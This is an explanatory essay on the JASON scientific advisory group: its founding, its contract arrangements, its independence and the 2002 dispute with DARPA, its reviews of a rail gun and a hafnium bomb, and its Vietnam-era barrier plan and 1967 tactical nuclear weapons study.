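# JASON and the fragility of independent scientific advice to defense agencies

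## What is JASON, and how does the government obtain its advice?

JASON is a group of about 70 scientists, most of them university professors, who hold security clearances and spend part of each summer answering technical questions for the US government. It began work in 1960. Its main customers are the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025), the intelligence agencies and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear warheads. Current members choose new ones. A member is called "a Jason".

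Outsiders know the group mostly through the science writer Ann Finkbeiner. Finkbeiner (2011), in *JASON past, present, and future*, estimated that half to three quarters of its studies are classified. The unclassified remainder can still matter a good deal in public. JASON finished a study of aging plutonium in March 2026, and it figures in the debate that Spaulding and Asplund (2026), in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, joined in October on the side of those who think the government does not need to hurry. (A pit is the plutonium core of a nuclear weapon's first stage.)

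### Founding and name

Physicists had built the atomic bomb during the Second World War, and after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, the US government wanted their help again. It now needed a younger generation of physicists who knew something about defense. In the summer of 1958, the physicists John Wheeler and Eugene Wigner and the economist Oskar Morgenstern ran Project 137, a study in which academic physicists worked on military problems. The physicist Sam Treiman, in an interview with the historian Finn Aaserud, treated Project 137 as JASON's beginning, and *Oral history interview with Marvin L. Goldberger* (Goldberger, 1986) covers the same history.

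Wheeler wanted a permanent defense laboratory, but he and Marvin Goldberger, another participant that summer, both turned down the offer to run one. Goldberger and some colleagues had been thinking of a private consulting firm. Instead, by Finkbeiner's account, about 20 atomic physicists, most of them theorists, formed a group in January 1960 that would meet in the summers and advise the government on nuclear matters, with Goldberger as first chairman. *JASON and the Bureaucrats* (2019), from the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), gives the year as 1959, presumably because the founders had agreed on the plan that December. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019), all the original members were physicists. They met each June and July in various places.

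The Pentagon called the scheme Project Sunrise. Mildred Goldberger, Marvin's wife, thought that name dull and suggested Jason, after the hero of Greek myth who led the Argonauts in search of the Golden Fleece. JASON is not an acronym, although the capital letters have led people to invent expansions such as "Junior Achiever, Somewhat Older Now."

JASON began as a few dozen professors with no office, so the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that does studies for the Pentagon, handled their pay, travel and secret documents. David Katcher, the group's first executive secretary, told Aaserud (1986), in *Interview of David Katcher*, that the physicist Charles Townes wanted administrators to stay out of the members' way and put the work ahead of their own convenience. Katcher was speaking a quarter of a century later and said that a stock of early papers had been thrown out, so accounts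 of the founding rely heavily on the founders' memories.

### From question to report

The sponsor is the agency that commissions a study, pays for it and owns the result. It starts with a question, which JASON requires to be specific, answerable and useful. The answer has to be technical, which Finkbeiner explains as equations and arguments from scientific first principles. One question from the 1960s was whether the right satellite could detect the infrared signature of an enemy missile's launch. Gerald Joyce, a biochemist who became head of the group in 2011, described working with each sponsor to find the right study. He planned to tell sponsors that the members did not think they could do useful social science, which agencies fighting insurgents sometimes requested. The group could be selective because at that time it had more requests than it could take.

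Finkbeiner described JASON's yearly cycle in *Science* in June 2019. Members and sponsors meet in spring to refine the questions. In summer, the members work on them together in La Jolla, California, for up to six weeks. Some come only four days a week, come for a single study, or skip a year. The regulars dislike this because they think most of the value comes from the long arguments. Other Jasons then criticize the draft report, and the sponsor receives the final version in autumn.

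That internal criticism matters more in JASON than it would in a university department. Scientists cannot send classified research to journals for review, and the few people who do such work mostly know one another, so a mistaken idea can persist for years. JASON's members regard checking this kind of science as their niche. Most of their own reports are also classified, and only other Jasons and the agency's readers review those.

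In one case that Finkbeiner was able to report, JASON studied a rail gun, a weapon that uses electric current to drive a projectile along two metal rails. The Pentagon's Research and Engineering office was paying to develop one for the army. JASON found that the gun could shoot farther and faster than ordinary artillery, but that making it small enough to fit on a tank would require too many unlikely breakthroughs. The office ended the program. Cases this clear are hard to find because JASON does not formally track what happens to its studies, and the effects of most reports are hidden in secret programs or hard to trace through ordinary government decisions. JASON's members believe they have saved the government billions of dollars, but Finkbeiner notes that this is speculation.

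### The umbrella contract

Agencies hire JASON's scientists through a nonprofit manager. The Institute for Defense Analyses was the first, the California research institute SRI took over in the early 1970s, and the MITRE Corporation of McLean, Virginia, is the third and current manager. MITRE mainly runs federally funded research centers, which are research organizations with long-term ties to a government agency. They are set up so that the agency can get work done without relying on its own civil servants or on companies that sell it equipment.

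Sources disagree on when MITRE took over. Physics World's *Last-minute intervention saves JASON government advisory panel from closure* (2019) puts it after 2002. Charles Levinson (2019) reports in the Reuters investigation *Inside a Trump-era purge of military scientists at a legendary think tank* that MITRE had renewed the contract every five years since the early 1990s. The Reuters date is better because MITRE's name is already on JASON's 1995 report on nuclear testing. The Pentagon office above MITRE did change in 2002.

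The Pentagon listed the manager's duties in a May 2026 notice, reproduced in HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*: at least four meetings a year, proposals for each study, final reports for each sponsor, bookkeeping, classified rooms and computers, and the daily administration of security. Without a manager, JASON's members would lose both their pay and the place where they can read classified documents.

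The contract is the indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity type, as an official explained to Aftergood (2019) in *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*. One Pentagon office signs a base contract, or umbrella contract, with MITRE, usually for five years. The Pentagon announced the current one in March 2021. The notice, carried by Defense Daily, gave a maximum of $46,980,753 and said the Pentagon was committing no money at signing. Work starts when an agency places a task order under the base contract, which is a small contract for one study. The Census Bureau, for example, can get a study from cleared physicists and statisticians by placing a task order and paying for it, without running a competition or finding a secure building.

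Many agencies have used JASON. Aftergood lists the NNSA, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs the spy satellites, but also the Census Bureau, the Department of Health and Human Services and the Department of Agriculture, for which JASON studied crop production. In its first decade, JASON worked for the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, now DARPA, mostly on missile defense and nuclear test bans. In the 1970s the CIA, NASA, the Navy and the new Department of Energy began asking it about submarines, supersonic airliners and the climate. The membership changed to suit the new questions, with some acrimony at first. When biologists joined in the 1990s, the group ran training sessions in which physicists learned to sequence DNA. By 2011 only half the members were physicists.

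The umbrella contract is vulnerable because only one office holds it. If it ends, other agencies cannot place task orders, even if they have their own money and questions. In 2002, when DARPA held the contract, JASON received $1.5 million a year from the Pentagon and $2.25 million from the Department of Energy and other agencies, according to the Nautilus Institute. About 60 percent of its income therefore came from outside the Pentagon, and all of it was at risk when DARPA broke with the group that year. The same problem arose on a larger scale in 2019. According to the Reuters investigation, seven agencies had asked for 15 studies that summer when the Pentagon declined to renew the contract. Another agency can write a new umbrella contract, but that can take months, and JASON had enough money for about one month.

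Few organizations are also available to manage JASON. HigherGov's *HQ003421D0010*, a database entry for the 2021 contract, lists a single bidder. For the next contract, the Pentagon planned to consider only federally funded research centers and their university counterparts, reasoning that the work had to be unbiased.

### Members, pay and cost

JASON does not publish a list of members, and published counts have probably varied more than the group's actual size. Finkbeiner gave 30 to 40 in 2011 and about 65 in 2019. POGO said about 40 in 2019, while Reuters and Physics World both said about 60. The Pentagon put the number at about 70 in May 2026. The apparent doubling since 2011 may reflect differences in who was counted, because Jasons can stay on as "senior advisers" after their active years and some counts may include them. When Finkbeiner's book on the group came out in 2006, the Federation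 of American Scientists (FAS) noted that its 36 interviewees were roughly half the membership, which implies about 70 members even then.

Most JASON members are academics, though WJCT's *After Pentagon Ends Contract, Top-Secret Scientists Group Vows To Carry On* (2019), an NPR report, says that some work in private industry. In 2011, one in ten members was a woman. Few members publicly acknowledge that they belong to the group, and in 2019 only the chair and vice-chair did.

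The daily fee was $850 in 2004 and about $1,200 in 2019. Six five-day weeks at the later rate come to $36,000, a good summer's income for a professor, though Finkbeiner says consulting for industry could pay ten times as much. Members cite other reasons for coming: the company, the novelty of the problems and an interest in the country's security. Their main sacrifice is six weeks of the summer, when academics get their own research done.

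JASON costs the government very little. Robert Levinson, in *Pentagon's Advisory Group, JASON, Survives Another Competition*, an analysis for Bloomberg Government, counted $46.2 million from fiscal year 2014 to 2020, an average of $6.6 million a year. That fits what members told Reuters, that JASON does 12 to 15 studies a year at about $500,000 each. Small jobs cost much less. Peter Zimmerman, a former State Department arms-control official whom POGO quotes, paid $20,000 for JASON to assess the "hafnium bomb", a proposed weapon the size of a hand grenade with the force of a small atomic bomb. The members found fatal flaws in the idea, and Congress soon ended the program. Spending on JASON has risen since 2020. By July 2026 the government had committed about $46.0 million under the 2021 contract, or roughly $8.5 million a year. That March, the Pentagon had posted a notice, listed in GovContractFinder's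 *Justification and Approval for Department of War's JASON Program* (2026), that it needed to raise the contract's ceiling. A single order for program management, recorded in HigherGov's *HQ003421D0010-HQ003426FE078* (2026), is worth up to $7.0 million for the year to February 2027.

Sources disagree about who pays for JASON's studies. Robert Levinson's analysis attributes all of the funding from 2014 to 2018 to the Pentagon, and the largest share after that to the Energy Department. But Ellen Williams, JASON's chair in 2019, told Reuters that the Pentagon paid only for the studies it commissioned, and the 2002 figures show other agencies paying more than half. The likeliest explanation is that when another agency transfers money to the Pentagon, which then places the order, contract databases list the Pentagon as the source.

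### What JASON is not

Unlike a research center, JASON has no permanent scientific staff and only occasionally does experiments, and its members go back to their universities. It differs considerably from the National Academy of Sciences, which also picks its own members but prefers unclassified work and can take years to finish a report.

JASON also says that it does not advise on policy. It will say whether a device can work and leave others to decide whether the country should build it. Sponsors sometimes ask it policy questions anyway. For the summer of 2019, according to Reuters, the National Science Foundation wanted to know what regulations would be appropriate to protect American intellectual property, which probably can't be answered from first principles.

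The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers outside groups that an agency establishes or "utilizes" for advice. Such a committee needs a fairly balanced membership, a federal officer at every meeting, and a charter that expires after two years unless the agency renews it. Its meetings must be open to the public unless there is a recognized reason, such as secrecy, to close them. JASON operates outside these rules, with closed meetings, an unpublished membership and no charter. The contract probably makes this lawful. In *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989), the Supreme Court read "utilized" narrowly. A year later, in *Food Chemical News v. Young*, a federal appeals court held that the Act did not cover a panel of experts that a private contractor had assembled to advise the Food and Drug Administration. JASON looks similar because it created itself and works through MITRE,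 but the Pentagon writes this contract for JASON alone, and neither case was about JASON.

Staying outside the Federal Advisory Committee Act spares JASON's members much supervision, but it also leaves them without a charter to cite when an agency loses interest. In March 2019 the government announced in the Federal Register that it was ending the Navy's 73-year-old research advisory committee. JASON's notice came in a message from a contracting officer to MITRE.

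## What made JASON independent of the agencies that paid it?

JASON has no charter, so its independence comes from its working arrangements. These determine who picks the members, who controls their income, who sets the questions, who controls the findings, and who decides on publication. An adviser can be independent in some of these respects but not others. One with a secure income, for example, may have no say over what happens to a report. JASON's independence is strong in membership, income and findings, fairly strong in the choice of questions, which its sponsors propose, and weak in publication.

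### The five parts

A steering committee of Jasons picks new members. In *Pentagon alienating elite science advisers* (Puzzanghera, 2002), members described the standards as significant research, a tenured post at a research university, and a willingness to give up much of every summer. Members can stay as long as they like unless JASON's management asks them to leave. An agency therefore can't pack the group with allies or wait for an awkward member's term to run out. FAS made this point in 2020 by comparing JASON with the Defense Business Board, a Pentagon panel to which the Trump administration had been appointing political allies. The government's power over membership is limited to keeping people out, since every Jason needs a security clearance.

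JASON chose its own members, and a group that recruits among its friends changes slowly. According to Palladium's *When Elite Physicists Advised Washington* (2022), the first members were all friends of the founders, though seven of them, about a third, later won Nobel Prizes. JASON did not invite a woman to join until the mid-1980s, Finkbeiner said in Edelstein's *Ann Finkbeiner's "The Jasons"* (2007), an online discussion of her history of the group. She thought JASON was probably no worse in this than science generally.

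Most members depend on universities for their income, so a tenured member who annoys the Air Force still has a job. This protection is limited, though, because government agencies also fund university laboratories. *Ask Few Questions, Get Few Answers* (Mello, 1995), a review for the anti-nuclear group Tri-Valley CAREs, raised this concern about a JASON study of the Energy Department's nuclear weapons program. The physicist Sidney Drell, who led the study, worked at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, which received about $180 million a year from the same department. Mello did not accuse Drell of dishonesty, and the center did particle physics rather than weapons work. Still, a department that can cut a laboratory's budget has some influence over its scientists, even if it doesn't set their salaries.

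Sponsors propose the questions, and JASON can turn one down or persuade the sponsor to ask a better one. In the 2007 discussion, Finkbeiner described JASON as a group that chooses both its questions and its employers, but it can't make an agency ask it anything. The questions also tend to cover one technical detail of a larger issue, so an official can accept JASON's answer in full and still decide the larger issue on other grounds.

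An agency has little control over JASON's findings, because it can ignore a finished report but not rewrite it. It can still influence what JASON sees. Much of the evidence in a classified study comes from the government, and Mello complained that officials select it carefully. Independence from the sponsor also does not make the members neutral. Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist who joined JASON in 1965, believed that most Jasons favored arms control at heart. His review of Finkbeiner's book, *The Jasons* (2006), added that the military knew this and valued their objectivity anyway.

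JASON has little power over publication because the sponsor owns the report. In 2019, DARPA refused on appeal to release even an unclassified JASON study from 2016, FAS reported.

### The break with DARPA

A dispute over the choice of members nearly ended JASON in 2002. DARPA had paid for much of the group's work for about 40 years, and the relationship had never been easy. Panofsky said that new DARPA directors generally resented JASON's independence at first but decided, after some experience, that the group was worth the nuisance.

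Tony Tether, who became DARPA's director in June 2001, broke the pattern. In DARPA's *Dr. Tony Tether*, an interview partly filmed in 2007, he recalled moving control of the agency's money from its separate offices to the director's office. He also recalled such strong support from Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld and Vice President Dick Cheney that the rest of the Pentagon bureaucracy could not interfere with DARPA.

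Late in 2001, DARPA told JASON to admit three people. Two were Silicon Valley executives, one from an internet company and one from a computer firm, and the third was an engineer from the Washington area. The Jasons who spoke to Puzzanghera declined to name them. After several discussions, the members refused to admit the three because they fell short of JASON's standards. DARPA replied that it supplied nearly half of JASON's budget and held the contract through which other agencies paid for the rest. Physics Today's *JASON Courts New Sponsor after DARPA Cancels Contract* (2002) reports that Roy Schwitters, a Jason at the University of Texas, described the demand as take it or leave it. JASON still refused, and DARPA canceled the contract.

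The two sides explained this differently. Jan Walker, a DARPA spokeswoman, said that JASON had been very valuable during the Cold War, on problems like detecting submarines, but had chosen to stay with physics while technology moved toward computing. Tether declined to comment. Steven Block, a Jason at Stanford, replied that nearly 40 percent of the members had doctorates in other fields, including computer science, and that the group had written 10 reports on biology between 1997 and 2001. His reply shows that JASON was not just a group of aging Cold War scientists, but it only partly answers DARPA, whose complaint was about information technology. By Block's own figure, most Jasons were still physicists.

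Several Jasons thought DARPA really wanted some control over the group's agenda. Congressional staff members told Physics Today that people on Capitol Hill widely saw the move as political. A political motive is plausible because some of JASON's findings conflicted with the Bush administration's positions on missile defense and nuclear testing. But this is an inference, and nearly all the testimony comes from JASON's side.

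Letting DARPA add three members would have set a dangerous precedent, even though three people in a group of about 50 would not have changed many reports. If DARPA could add them by threatening the contract, it could do the same the next year, and other sponsors would learn that JASON's membership was negotiable. Representative Rush Holt, a New Jersey Democrat, made a similar argument in a letter to the leaders of the House defense committees on March 26, 2002, which is reprinted in *Rep. Holt Expresses Concern Over DOD Decision to Disband JASON* (2002), a bulletin from the American Institute of Physics. Holt wrote that the advice would lose its objectivity if the Pentagon chose the members, and that JASON needed a decision by April 1 to hold its spring meeting as planned.

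Other supporters were calling and e-mailing people at all levels of the Pentagon. John Marburger, the White House science adviser, publicly praised the group. The decisive step seems to have been a polite note from the office of the secretary of defense to the Research and Engineering office, which is directly above DARPA. By Finkbeiner's account, the note was a request to consider whether it made sense to keep JASON. The Research and Engineering office decided that it did.

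The Research and Engineering office signed a new $3.3 million contract on May 10, running through the end of the year, according to Physics Today's *JASON Back in Business with New Defense Contract* (2002). MITRE stayed on as manager. JASON had about 15 studies to work on and planned to meet in La Jolla that summer as usual. But the dispute, which came within a year of the September 11 attacks, had done some damage. Steven Koonin, a Caltech physicist who chaired JASON, said the loss of money had delayed several projects, some of them relevant to counterterrorism.

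### Why JASON could afford to refuse

Members risked little income by refusing, because a Jason who lost the summer fee still had a professor's salary. If they had been full-time employees of an advisory company, voting to refuse would have put their jobs at risk.

Refusing was very expensive for JASON as an organization, because the other agencies' money came through the same contract. But senior officials had a reason to step in, since the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies would also have lost an adviser if JASON had ended. The new contract mattered so much because it let other agencies fund JASON again, even though the Research and Engineering office offered somewhat less of its own money than DARPA had.

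The friends higher up were therefore decisive. Finkbeiner judges that JASON would have gone out of business without the calls and e-mails. Who persuaded whom remains unclear, and Panofsky noted that Finkbeiner's book had left the process out, in what he called polite deference to the administration. Help came from Rumsfeld's own office, which is a little surprising given how well he protected DARPA in other matters. Perhaps the sums were too small for anyone there to share DARPA's annoyance.

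Such help depends on who is in office. In 2011, Finkbeiner wrote that JASON's position now seemed secure, and argued that a government that wants honest advice should want an adviser "independent enough to divorce you." In 2019, the office that had rescued JASON dropped it.

### Other ways to build an advisory body

The Pentagon appoints most of the outside scientists who advise it, and many come from the defense industry. It appointed the members of the Defense Science Board, which was its most senior science panel for decades. The military services have their own boards, and the Department of the Air Force named 14 members to one in July 2026 (Smith, 2026, *DAF Names 14 Scientific Advisory Board Members*). Such advisers can be expert and frank, but the department can decline to reappoint them, and those who work for contractors have employers that sell to the department.

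A few small groups of academics look more like JASON. Finkbeiner names the Information Science and Technology group, which advises DARPA, and Britain's Blackett Group, which advises the Ministry of Defence. Their sponsors founded them and help choose their members, who typically leave after a few years. Jasons stay much longer. When Gerald Joyce became head of JASON in 2011, he had been a member for 14 years, which was still below the median length of service. Long-serving members remember past programs, which helps new officials who are hearing an old idea for the first time.

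Like JASON, the National Academy of Sciences chooses its own members, and it publishes more of its work because more of it is unclassified. But its preference for open work and its slow pace make it a poor choice for an agency that must make a decision about a secret program by the end of the year.

Research centers such as RAND have no difficulty with secret work, and they can take on far larger projects than JASON can. *RAND NDRI Lands $452M WHS Research & Analysis Task Order* (Jamison, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Pentagon gave RAND's National Defense Research Institute a task order worth $452.5 million for research, modeling, simulations and war games. That is nearly ten times the original ceiling of JASON's 2021 contract. The order pays for permanent staff who can work on a problem all year, which professors on summer break cannot do, but it also makes many of their jobs depend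 on one client. A RAND manager who received a demand like DARPA's in 2002 would have to think about layoffs, which JASON's steering committee did not have to do.

### The rail gun and the hafnium bomb

Sponsors dislike discussing particular JASON studies, so they gave Finkbeiner a hypothetical example. In it, an agency director wants a technology that turns out not to work. The agency's own advisory board is reluctant to end the work and recommends further research. The director suspects the board is just being polite and goes to JASON. One sponsor said that giving JASON an unworkable technology was like throwing raw meat to a lion.

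The army's rail gun is the closest real case. *Army Electromagnetic (EM) Gun Program* (2004), a set of U.S. Army slides, promoted the gun as a chance to revolutionize firepower and mentioned the leadership's endorsement. The program was still running in June 2004, so the Research and Engineering office must already have held JASON's contract when it ended the gun on JASON's advice. JASON therefore told the office it most depended on that one of the office's own projects would not work. Finkbeiner gives no date or text for the study, so it is hard to know what else the officials considered. The advice was also specific to a gun small enough for a tank. The navy shelved a separate rail gun but, according to the defense website 19FortyFive, fired it again in February 2025, mainly to test materials and sensors for hypersonic weapons.

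More is known about the hafnium review, and it is less encouraging. One form of the metal hafnium has nuclei that hold extra energy and release it slowly, with a half-life of 31 years. In January 1999, Carl Collins of the University of Texas at Dallas reported that X-rays from a dental machine had sped up the release by a few percent. If all the nuclei released their energy at once, a piece the size of a golf ball would have the force of 10 tons of explosive. But the reported effect was about a million times larger than nuclear theory allowed, and the measurements were noisy.

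Peter Zimmerman, then an arms-control official, thought the idea was bad physics and wanted the best possible check before opposing it. The idea mattered to the State Department because the bomb's promoters argued that it would not count as a nuclear weapon and so would escape the treaties against nuclear testing. In *The Strange Tale of the Hafnium Bomb*, Zimmerman recalled asking JASON whether the proposed mechanism agreed with known physics and whether Collins had demonstrated the effect. He also asked whether anyone was likely, within 20 years, to produce useful quantities of the material or find a practical way to set it off. JASON answered no to all of these questions.

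Koonin led the panel, and its members called the experiment "inconclusive, at best," according to Physics Today's *Conflicting Results on a Long-Lived Nuclear Isomer of Hafnium Have Wider Implications* (2004). They said that even if a chain reaction were possible, the hafnium would blow itself apart too early and fizzle. One panelist was Richard Garwin of IBM, so the rule about university tenure that Jasons cited in 2002 evidently had exceptions. The panel suggested a definitive test with a much stronger X-ray source. A team at Argonne National Laboratory reported in 2001 that it had run one and found no effect. Collins objected to the target's design, so the team changed it and repeated the test in 2002, and again found no effect.

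JASON did this work for $20,000, which Zimmerman called a token payment, so it is very unlikely to have done it for the money. It also criticized a technology that DARPA was pursuing, even though DARPA held JASON's contract at the time. This is good evidence that JASON was independent of DARPA, but weaker evidence that it will disappoint a client, because the client in this case expected and wanted a negative answer.

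Zimmerman assumed that the negative report would end the program, and later called this naive. Under the new administration, DARPA instead expanded the work and set up a panel to consider how to make the material in bulk. The panel's chairman invited Collins to its first meeting in May 2003 but refused to invite anyone from the Argonne team, saying that this would be too disruptive. That August, five panel members asked for an independent review of the evidence before the work continued, but DARPA had not arranged one by the following spring. The program was still running in May 2004, although DARPA had cut its budget by about half. By Zimmerman's account, Congress barred the Pentagon from spending money on the idea only after the Washington Post's magazine had put it on the cover. POGO's version has Congress acting soon after JASON's review, but the gap was about five years.

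The Institute for Defense Analyses, which gets most of its money from the Pentagon, was also blunt when a senior Pentagon official asked it about the same problem in 2002. Its researchers concluded that Collins's 1999 paper was flawed and should not have passed peer review. An organization that depends on its client can evidently say no to it, at least when the science is this one-sided and someone senior has asked for a real assessment.

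### Repeat customers

JASON has to sell its studies. Joyce said in 2011 that its budget was the sum of the work it was doing, and he planned to ask regular sponsors which kinds of expertise they needed most. Relying on repeat customers gives JASON a reason to please them. It could do so by accepting questions that are likely to produce good news, without distorting any findings.

Mello thought this had happened in 1994, when the Energy Department asked JASON to review its program for maintaining nuclear warheads without test explosions. The department asked what the program contributed to science, to skills at the weapons laboratories and to confidence in the warheads. It did not ask which of the proposed facilities were necessary, how they ranked, or whether their benefits justified their cost. In Mello's view, the questions it did ask guaranteed a favorable report. While the study was still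 a draft, the department was already planning to reprint it for wide distribution. Mello also opposed the program for other reasons and was not neutral, but the abstract of JASON's own report lists the questions, and cost is not among them. JASON could have pressed for harder questions, but on Mello's reading it was not asked any and did not volunteer to answer them.

The usual reply is that agencies pay JASON to be blunt. Sponsors told Finkbeiner that the Jasons were often arrogant and naive but reliably objective, and that sponsors asked JASON only when they really wanted the answer. An agency that wants reassurance can get it from a board it appointed itself, so JASON would have little to offer if it became less candid. In 2011 the group had more requests than it could take on, and in 2026 its contract had a higher ceiling. Both facts fit this argument.

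This reply works well for the rail gun, where the office that heard the advice could cancel the project and save the money, but less well when an agency's own budget depends on the answer. Such an agency may want JASON's reputation more than its judgment. The officials who most need a blunt answer are therefore also the least likely to ask for one. DARPA, for example, was pursuing hafnium weapons, but the State Department hired JASON to look at them. In the nuclear weapons program, Congress has sometimes got around this problem by barring further money for a project until JASON has reviewed it.

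## What did independence fail to prevent during the Vietnam War?

JASON's independence did not let its members control what officials did with their reports, a serious weakness during the Vietnam War. In the summer of 1966, scientists working under JASON's name told the secretary of defense that bombing North Vietnam was failing, and designed an electronic barrier that some of them hoped would replace it. The military built much of the barrier and kept bombing. That same year, four Jasons alarmed by talk of using nuclear weapons in the war began a report arguing against it. They left out their moral objections because they thought including them would make the analysis look biased. The scientists reached their own findings in both cases, but the government used the barrier for its own purposes, and readers of the nuclear report could not see why its writers had produced it.

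### The barrier

The United States began sustained bombing of North Vietnam in early 1965, partly to stop the flow of men and supplies to the south. A year later it had not stopped, and several prominent scientists from Harvard and MIT persuaded Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara to sponsor a summer study of the war. McNamara asked them to look at a fence across the infiltration trails, along with warning systems, night-vision devices and ways to defoliate the forest. JASON's steering committee joined the effort.

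Most of the details come from the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war, which leaked in 1971. *Science Against The People* (Brown, Brown and colleagues, 1972) reprinted long extracts and added interviews with several Jasons. The pamphlet, by members of the Berkeley branch of Scientists and Engineers for Social and Political Action (SESPA), a radical group, was meant as an attack on JASON, but the extracts are useful whether or not one accepts its argument.

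The study's 47 scientists heard secret briefings from the Pentagon, the CIA, the State Department and the White House. By the end of August they had concluded that the bombing had no measurable direct effect on North Vietnam's ability to support the fighting in the south. The North was a farming country with little industry to destroy, its transport was primitive but flexible, and most of its weapons came from abroad. The scientists also rejected the argument that enough damage would break the country's will, since nobody could measure how damage affected will. They saw no firm basis for concluding that any feasible level of American effort would achieve the war's stated aims.

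The Pentagon's historians thought that such a harsh verdict gave the scientists some obligation to suggest an alternative. The scientists proposed a barrier in two parts. The part against people on foot would run for about 100 kilometers, along the southern edge of the demilitarized zone between the two Vietnams and into Laos. Aircraft would scatter small mines called Gravel over the valleys and slopes, along with acoustic sensors to detect the explosions when someone stepped on one. Patrol planes would listen day and night and call in other planes to drop cluster bombs. Aircraft would then mine the area again. The part against trucks would have a sensor every mile or so along the roads.

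The plan called for 20 million Gravel mines and 10,000 cluster bombs a month, which accounted for most of its estimated cost of $800 million a year. The scientists expected North Vietnam to sweep the mines, fool the sensors or go around the barrier through Cambodia, so they described a continuing "battle of the barrier" in which new weapons and sensors would replace the old ones as they stopped working.

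Marvin Goldberger, who led JASON until 1966, told SESPA that by then he considered the American role in the war completely immoral. He saw the barrier as a realistic way to get out, one that would replace the air war, greatly reduce civilian casualties and perhaps let the fighting shrink until the New York Times reported it on page 34. The plan described the ground for the foot barrier as virtually unpopulated, which made this hope more reasonable. But *JASON in Europe* (Ienna and Turchetti, 2023), a history of the later protests, describes the trail region as densely populated, and the sensors could not distinguish a soldier from a farmer.

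McNamara approved the project within weeks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff were less enthusiastic, mainly because they feared the money would come out of their existing programs. By late 1967, the anti-truck part was operating in Laos under the name Igloo White. Fighter jets dropped acoustic and seismic sensors, some disguised as plants, and a patrol plane relayed their signals to computers at an air base in Thailand. Staff there used the data to plan air strikes on targets the pilots usually never saw. Elsewhere, soldiers buried sensors beside trails and called the artillery when the sensors detected someone coming.

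The bombing of the North continued until 1968, and President Nixon escalated it again in 1972. According to Ienna and Turchetti, Goldberger later complained that the barrier had become an "add on, and not a substitute," and blamed the military. His account of 1966 is fair, but the risk was foreseeable. The scientists had no way to make the barrier conditional on an end to the bombing, and an air force has no particular reason to stop bombing old targets just because it has a new way to find others.

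This defense is weaker for what some Jasons did later. In 1970 the Pentagon planned to close the office that had developed the sensors, because the office had shown that the system worked. General John Deane, the office's director, told Congress the next year that members of its scientific advisory committee had persuaded the Pentagon's research chief not to close it. Deane named six people, and three were Jasons: Richard Garwin, David Caldwell and Harold Lewis, who was JASON's chairman when the pamphlet appeared. The office stayed open, with a new mission to adapt the sensors for use around the world.

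### Was it JASON?

Freeman Dyson, a physicist at the Institute for Advanced Study and a longtime JASON member, denied that the barrier was a JASON project. In *Misconceptions about JASON in Vietnam*, a 1998 interview for Web of Stories, he attributed it to "JASON East", a separate, higher-level group in Massachusetts that borrowed JASON's name and administration while the real JASON was in California.

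Goldberger also thought that JASON had been blamed for other people's work, but he divided that work differently. By his account, the combined group met in Massachusetts for three weeks of briefings and chose two topics, the bombing and the barrier. The "true Jason group" then worked on the barrier in Santa Barbara. Goldberger is probably the better witness, because he helped choose JASON's topics that year and was speaking only six years later. The Institute for Defense Analyses, which then managed JASON, also listed papers on air-dropped mines and manned barriers among JASON's work for 1967.

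If Goldberger is right, Dyson's distinction does little to help JASON, because it would leave the group responsible for the barrier and give outsiders much of the credit for criticizing the bombing. In practice, Jasons worked on both. Donald Glaser, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist at Berkeley, told SESPA that he had helped analyze the bombing.

### The nuclear weapons report

Dyson said that his main work on Vietnam began with a remark at a cocktail party. Maxwell Taylor, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs who was advising President Johnson, said that it might be fun to drop a nuclear weapon once in a while, just to see what the other side would do. The Los Angeles Times' *A Bad Idea in Vietnam, an Even Worse Idea Today* dates the remark to the spring of 1966 and attributes it only to a senior Pentagon official. In *What is JASON?*, the physicist Steven Weinberg instead recalled a rumor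 that members heard during a summer study, that someone in the Pentagon or the White House was pushing for nuclear weapons in Vietnam or Laos.

Dyson could not tell whether Taylor was serious, and Weinberg never learned whether there had been a serious plan. Other officials told the Los Angeles Times that people around the Pentagon had repeatedly talked that year about using nuclear weapons to block the mountain passes into Laos. Dyson, Weinberg, Robert Gomer and S. Courtenay Wright decided to study the question themselves, which was unusual because JASON's sponsors normally propose the questions.

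The result was a secret report, *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia* (Dyson, Gomer and colleagues, 1967). It covered only attacks on military targets in the war zone and set aside moral judgments. The four scientists spent a combined three months on it and called most of their conclusions tentative.

"Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia," a 1967 JASON study, argued that the United States would struggle to find targets worth hitting with nuclear weapons. The weapons could destroy bridges and airfields, but North Vietnamese and Viet Cong soldiers moved in small groups under the trees. In an American exercise, a reconnaissance plane flew eight sorties over practice targets, including a tank company and a missile site, and spotted none of them. More firepower would not make targets easier to find. A nuclear version of the existing bombing campaign against supply lines would need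 about 3,000 weapons a year, and porters with bicycles would still get through.

Blocking the trails was the more promising idea. A few hundred large weapons could flatten enough forest to close the routes from China and Laos. But by the report's guess, 50,000 men could reopen a substantial fraction of the trails in a month or two, and because "a tree can only be blown down once," a second round of explosions would do much less.

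The scientists also considered whether fallout could keep people from crossing a line. If weapons spread Y megatons' worth of radioactive fission products evenly over a strip L miles long, someone walking across it two weeks later at three miles an hour would receive about 800 × Y/L rem, a unit of radiation dose. The depth of the strip makes no difference, because a deeper strip takes longer to cross but has proportionally thinner fallout. The report took 40 rem as an acceptable dose for a soldier, so an effective barrier had to deliver at least that much. That required one megaton for every 20 miles, renewed every two weeks, or 130 megatons a year for a 100-mile front. People living 200 miles downwind would then receive roughly 400 rem a year, which the report considered a lethal threat. Friendly residents would have to leave, and if the residents were not friendly, the barrier would mainly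 be a weapon against civilians.

War games at RAND had made nuclear weapons look much more effective. In one, 208 of them killed 140,000 enemy troops in 30 days. Dyson and colleagues replied that RAND's players had marched 310,000 men through mountain passes within a few days, which no sensible enemy would do, and that the results were probably too high by a factor of ten. They added that a longer game would end in stalemate, with the enemy back in the forest.

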